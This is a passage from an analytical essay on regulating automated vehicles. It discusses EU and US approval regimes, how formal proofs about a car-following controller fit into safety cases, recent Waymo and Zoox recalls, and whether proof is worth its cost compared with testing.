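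In the European Union, vehicles need type approval before sale. UN regulations under the 1958 agreement enter this system either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025), so Regulation No. 185 can enter EU law. The EU has also had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The Global Technical Regulation allows self-certification, so the US could adopt it without introducing type approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft regulation, emphasises that the draft sets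 no single performance figure. Assessors must therefore judge safety arguments, and the value of a proof depends on how well it fits into such an argument.

### An output guarantee inside a safety case

One example is the claim that, on dry motorways at up to 30 m/s, Brosowsky's car-following controller never makes the car hit the vehicle ahead.

As before, clipping enforces the upper limit on acceleration, and induction over time shows that a car that stays within this limit can always stop in time. The proof depends on the assumptions in the table, which also lists evidence a developer might offer for each one.

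| Assumption | Possible evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes at 7 m/s² within 0.5 s | Brake tests with worn tyres and full load, plus a proven limit on computing time | An unnoticed wet patch |
| The radar overstates the gap by at most 2 m, an error that the limit allows for | Comparison with precise reference measurements | Conditions missing from the comparison |
| The sensors detect every vehicle ahead | Detection tests that include motorcycles and stationary cars | Unusual vehicles and loads |
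| The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Published braking tests | Some cars brake harder |
| Other cars cut in only beyond the safe distance | None, because real drivers cut in closer | The assumption is false |
| The deployed code matches the formula | Code review or a proof about the clipping code | Faults in the processor |

The table's assumption about cut-ins is false, so the developer must either restrict the claim to traffic without close cut-ins or add a separate argument for them, for instance that the car brakes early when a neighbouring vehicle drifts towards its lane. The other rows rest on measurements, so although the proof is certain, the overall claim is only as reliable as the least reliable measurement.

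The proof still makes the testing easier. Suppose the car comes up behind one vehicle per mile, and one missed detection in 100 leads to a death. To keep deaths from this cause below 1.10 per 100 million miles, the sensors may miss at most about one vehicle in 900,000. Showing this takes about 2.7 million independent encounters without a miss, or 2.7 million miles instead of 272 million. The test needs fewer miles because missed detections are more common than deaths. But the calculation depends on the figure of one in 100, which needs its own evidence, and leaves no allowance for other causes of death.

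### Would a constraint have prevented recent failures?

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites news reports of two software recalls in May 2025. One covered roughly 1,200 Waymo cars. NHTSA had opened an investigation the year before, after Waymo cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

A linear constraint on the planned path can keep the car away from a barrier only if the barrier is represented in A and b. If the sensors missed a thin chain, or the software classified it as harmless, the matrix would have no row for it. A path straight through the chain would then satisfy every constraint, and a verifier would correctly prove that it did. The constraint helps only when the software has identified the barrier correctly and the planner would otherwise produce a path through it. Collisions with chains and gates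 suggest a fault in perception or the specification more than a planner that violated known limits.

The other recall followed a crash in Las Vegas involving an empty Zoox robotaxi. Zoox traced the problem to software that could wrongly predict another car's movement. If the limit b comes from the other car's predicted path, a wrong prediction makes b wrong too.

A different specification might have worked here. The limit could allow for everything the other car might do, including stopping in the robotaxi's path, rather than rely on one prediction. At 18 m/s (40 mph), with half a second to respond and braking at 7 m/s², the robotaxi needs about 32 metres to stop. It would therefore have to slow down for any car that might pull out within 32 metres. Applied to every driveway, this rule would make the service very slow, which is why planners use predictions. The developer would have to decide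 which movements are reasonable to expect, as in RSS, because a proof about the network can't establish that.

Limits on a car's own commands cannot prevent some crashes. A Tucson.com article, *Data*, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. A limit on braking could have helped only if the Waymo car had braked needlessly. The same article reports that Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. The pause kept these difficult inputs out of the region where the cars operate until the fix was ready.

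### Is proof worth its cost?

Ghalan and colleagues argue that testing is limited because test cases are finite, while a disturbance such as fog can have infinitely many strengths. They cite Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, who argued in 2018 that testing whole vehicles can't by itself provide the confidence that deployment requires. In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated how far test fleets would have to drive, and called for new testing methods and for regulations that adapt as the technology develops. RAND's work supports looking for evidence beyond road mileage, but it doesn't specifically support formal proof.

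The doubts about proof concern how much of the car it covers. Ghalan and colleagues also cite a survey in which Sayan Mitra and colleagues find that the number of values in camera data fundamentally limits traditional mathematical guarantees. Paolo Burgio and colleagues add that an automated car mixes components engineers can inspect with others they can't. Waymo makes a related argument against waiting for perfect technology, citing RAND modelling in which deploying slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. A proof requirement could lead to deaths if it held back a fleet that already had 95% fewer serious crashes.

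These objections matter much more for some proofs than for others. Clipping an acceleration command takes almost no effort, so even a small benefit justifies it. The camera-based braking proofs took over 1,000 hours of computing and cover only generated images. A developer with a limited budget would probably prevent more crashes by putting that effort into detecting chains and gates.

The benefit also depends on how many crashes the proved property could prevent. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, so a car-following guarantee could prevent only the small number of these crashes that remain. A company with a new fleet has no such record and can't rely on Waymo's. For that company, the practical advantage of a proof is that it's available before the cars drive their first mile.
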